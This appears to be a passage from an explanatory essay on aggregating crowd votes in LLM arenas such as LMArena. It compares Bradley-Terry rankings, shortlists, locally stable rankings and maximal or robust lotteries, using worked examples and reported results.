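People with identical tastes still vote partly by chance, so an accurate description of a few voter types should not predict nearly every vote with 95% confidence. Two extra rankings were enough here because many candidate rankings had extreme scores, probably from fitting scores for 52 models to very few votes.

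Moondra and colleagues also made shortlists of models, which readers could use more easily than a ranking for a narrow category such as Dutch creativity. They report that a shortlist of six models covers twice as many votes as the top six of the pooled ranking. But Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 10.6% of votes when it heads the pooled ranking and 16.2% when it heads one of the shortlists. The same model should cover the same votes in both, so coverage seems to have been measured differently for the two lists, and the comparison is unreliable.

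### One ranking with room for minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single ranking but change which models appear near the top. If 70% of users rank five models from A (best) to E (worst) and the other 30% rank them in the opposite order, Bradley-Terry puts E last, although that 30% of users like it best.

Their ranking has to satisfy local stability, a condition from *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017). A shortlist of k models is locally stable if, for each model left off the list, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every model on the list. A ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on are all locally stable shortlists.

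| Top of the ranking | Largest share allowed | Users who prefer E to all of these |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% |
| A, B | 50% | 30% |
| A, B, C | 33% | 30% |
| A, B, C, D | 25% | 30% |

The Bradley-Terry order fails at four places, while the order A, B, C, E, D passes at every length. The arena's operators don't need to know who the 30% are or what they have in common.

Local stability guarantees a large group of voters one model it likes, but it doesn't guarantee the group a share of places proportional to its size. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that if an arena asks users to rank k models at a time, it can't even check whether a shortlist of k models satisfies one standard form of proportional representation.

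Exact stability is sometimes impossible for committees in general, as Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*, showed. Haghtalab and colleagues adapt their method, which allows a larger share than 1/k. For a shortlist of eight, it works roughly as follows:

1. Find a lottery over groups of four models that is close to stable, meaning that few users would prefer any one outside model to a group drawn from it.
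2. From the groups in the lottery, choose the one that leaves the fewest users dissatisfied. A user is dissatisfied if more than three-quarters of random draws would give them a better favourite.
3. Repeat the process for the dissatisfied users only, with two places, then one, then one.

Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users dissatisfied. Among users satisfied in the first round, those who still prefer a given outside model to the shortlist make up at most 8/k of the whole crowd. This limit halves with each round, to 4/k in the second and 2/k in the third, so the total across all rounds is at most 16/k, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

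To build a full ranking, Haghtalab and colleagues join shortlists of one, two, four, eight and more models end to end, which loosens the limit from 16/k to about 64/k. The first limit exceeds 100% for any shortlist of fewer than 16 models, and the second does so for the first 63 places of a ranking. The guarantee therefore sets no meaningful limit for the top ten, and the case for the method depends on how it performs in tests.

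### How the minority rule did on Arena's data

The test used the 20 models with the highest pooled scores in LMArena's July 2025 release and the 20 largest prompt categories. Each category's ranking and share of the votes came from real votes, but the users were simulated. Each user belonged to one category and had that category's ranking with some random changes.

The Bradley-Terry ranking failed at the top four and top five with few random changes, failed only at the top five with more, and passed at every length with many. The new method passed at every length, as did a simpler version that adds one model at a time and has no guarantee.

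The failures look fairly mild. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the favourite in the two largest categories, which had 17% and 13% of the simulated users, but it ranked sixth in the Bradley-Terry order. Their combined 30% exceeds the limits for four and five places but not for three, which matches where the ranking failed. The second choice was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro in one category and ChatGPT-4o in the other. These two models topped the ranking, so most users whose favourite was missing could still find their second choice immediately. Local stability depends on how many users prefer a missing model and doesn't measure how much they lose without it.

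The simulation also treats every difference between category rankings as real. The smallest categories each had about 2% of the votes, or fewer than 3,000. With those votes spread over the release's 53 models, each score has an interval of at least ±60 points, so some of the simulated disagreement is probably noise.

The method would be hard to run on the real site because the number of comparisons it needs from each user grows roughly in proportion to the shortlist's length. In one simulated run, the version with a guarantee needed 39,080 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons and a maximum of 95. The simpler version needed 74,150 users, with a median of five and a maximum of 45. In the 2023–24 log that Chen and colleagues studied, Arena's voters averaged only 3.7 votes each.

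The method also chooses each pair of models based on the user's earlier answers, so Arena could not apply it to old votes. And it assumes that, for any two models, a user prefers the same one whatever the prompt.

### Choosing a model at random

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. A model drawn with these probabilities will win, on average, at least half of the votes against any single rival. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) traces the idea to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

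Suppose A gets 55% of the votes against B, B gets 60% against C, and C gets 60% against A. Every model loses to another, so no single choice is safe. The maximal lottery picks A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. Against A, it wins

0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 50%

and the results against B and C are also 50%. If one model beats all the others, the lottery always picks that model, however large the minority that dislikes it.

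A company can't crowd out its rivals by entering several copies of a model, because the copies share one model's probability. But the lottery needs votes on every pair of models. Bradley-Terry can estimate a missing result from other matches, whereas Khalaf and colleagues count a pair without votes as an even split. They therefore kept only 23 models in their Arena study, although Arena lists more than 400.

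Maximal lotteries can also change abruptly when the mix of voters changes. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of voters and three models, here called X, Y and Z.

| Match | English voters | Spanish voters |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X wins 80% | X wins 80% |
| Y against Z | Y wins 80% | Y wins 80% |
| X against Z | X wins 80% | X wins 20% |

If 51% of voters are English, X beats both rivals and the lottery always picks X. If 49% are English, Z narrowly beats X, and the lottery picks X 49.5% of the time, Z 49.5% and Y 1%. A shift of two percentage points in the voters therefore raises Z's chance of being picked from zero to almost half. Bradley-Terry would rank the models X, Y, Z in both cases, and their scores would hardly change.

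Khalaf and colleagues' robust lottery addresses this by keeping the groups' votes separate. It chooses the probabilities that give the best worst-case result across a range of possible voter mixes. At the widest setting, the range includes every mix, so the lottery makes the result as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In the example, it picks X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third. Its lowest win rate against any rival in either group is 40%, whereas always choosing X would win only 20% against Z among Spanish voters. The lottery is worse for English voters, because always choosing X would win at least half of their votes against any rival.

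On the Arena votes in four languages, the ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its choices between Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On unseen votes, it did better than the ordinary lottery in the worst-served language and slightly worse in the best-served ones. Khalaf and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they grouped HUMAINE's votes by ethnicity.

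That is better evidence than coverage, because the votes were not used in the fit. It is less certain which models belong in the mix. The 2,565 Chinese votes covered 253 pairs of models, about ten votes per pair, so a typical win rate had a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A method that looks for the worst result across four languages and 23 rivals will often pick one that is partly due to chance.

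Lotteries also don't produce a ranking directly. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot and colleagues build a ranking by computing a lottery, placing the models it picks at the top, then removing them and repeating with the rest. In one of their comparisons, the competitor that came first under this method was seventh by Borda count.

### A plain ranking with its electorate stated

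The crowd that splits 70–30 over models A to E shows how differently the rules can treat the same preferences.

| Rule | What it would publish | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ranking | A, B, C, D, E | Votes |
| Portfolio | One ranking from A to E and one from E to A | Votes with labels that separate the groups |
| Locally stable ranking | A, B, C, E, D | Many linked votes from each user |
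| Maximal lottery | Always A | Votes on every pair |
| Robust lottery | A half the time, E half the time | Votes on every pair in each group |

A and E are each one group's favourite and the other's last choice, but readers might take the robust lottery's result to mean that the two are about equally good. The portfolio describes the crowd correctly, but readers have to know which of its rankings applies to them. The lottery and the portfolio both need labels for the groups, and an arena with such labels could instead publish each group's results beside the pooled ranking. Of the new rules, only the locally stable ranking protects a group nobody has identified, but it needs far more votes per person than Arena gets.

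For now, an arena would do better to publish its pooled ranking along with its prompt mix, what it knows about its voters, and the win rates for each large category. Readers could then reweight the results for their own needs, as pollsters do with post-stratification. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interface in which readers choose which kinds of prompt count and see how Arena's ranking changes. Computer science researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) preferred arena rankings to fixed tests, and the study recommends that leaderboards add results by field and information about voters. Arena can already describe its prompts in detail, but it would have to survey its voters to say much about them.

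A description of the voters won't stop people from misusing the ranking. Termignon and colleagues call positions on the French government's leaderboard indicative, not definitive, but a reader in a hurry still sees a winner. Researchers interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, for *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026). Many couldn't tell what a score meant for their own project, and they said raw scores would push them towards the top model even if another worked as well and suited the city's values better. An arena could reduce that pressure, without new votes or theory, by listing models together when the votes don't show which is better.
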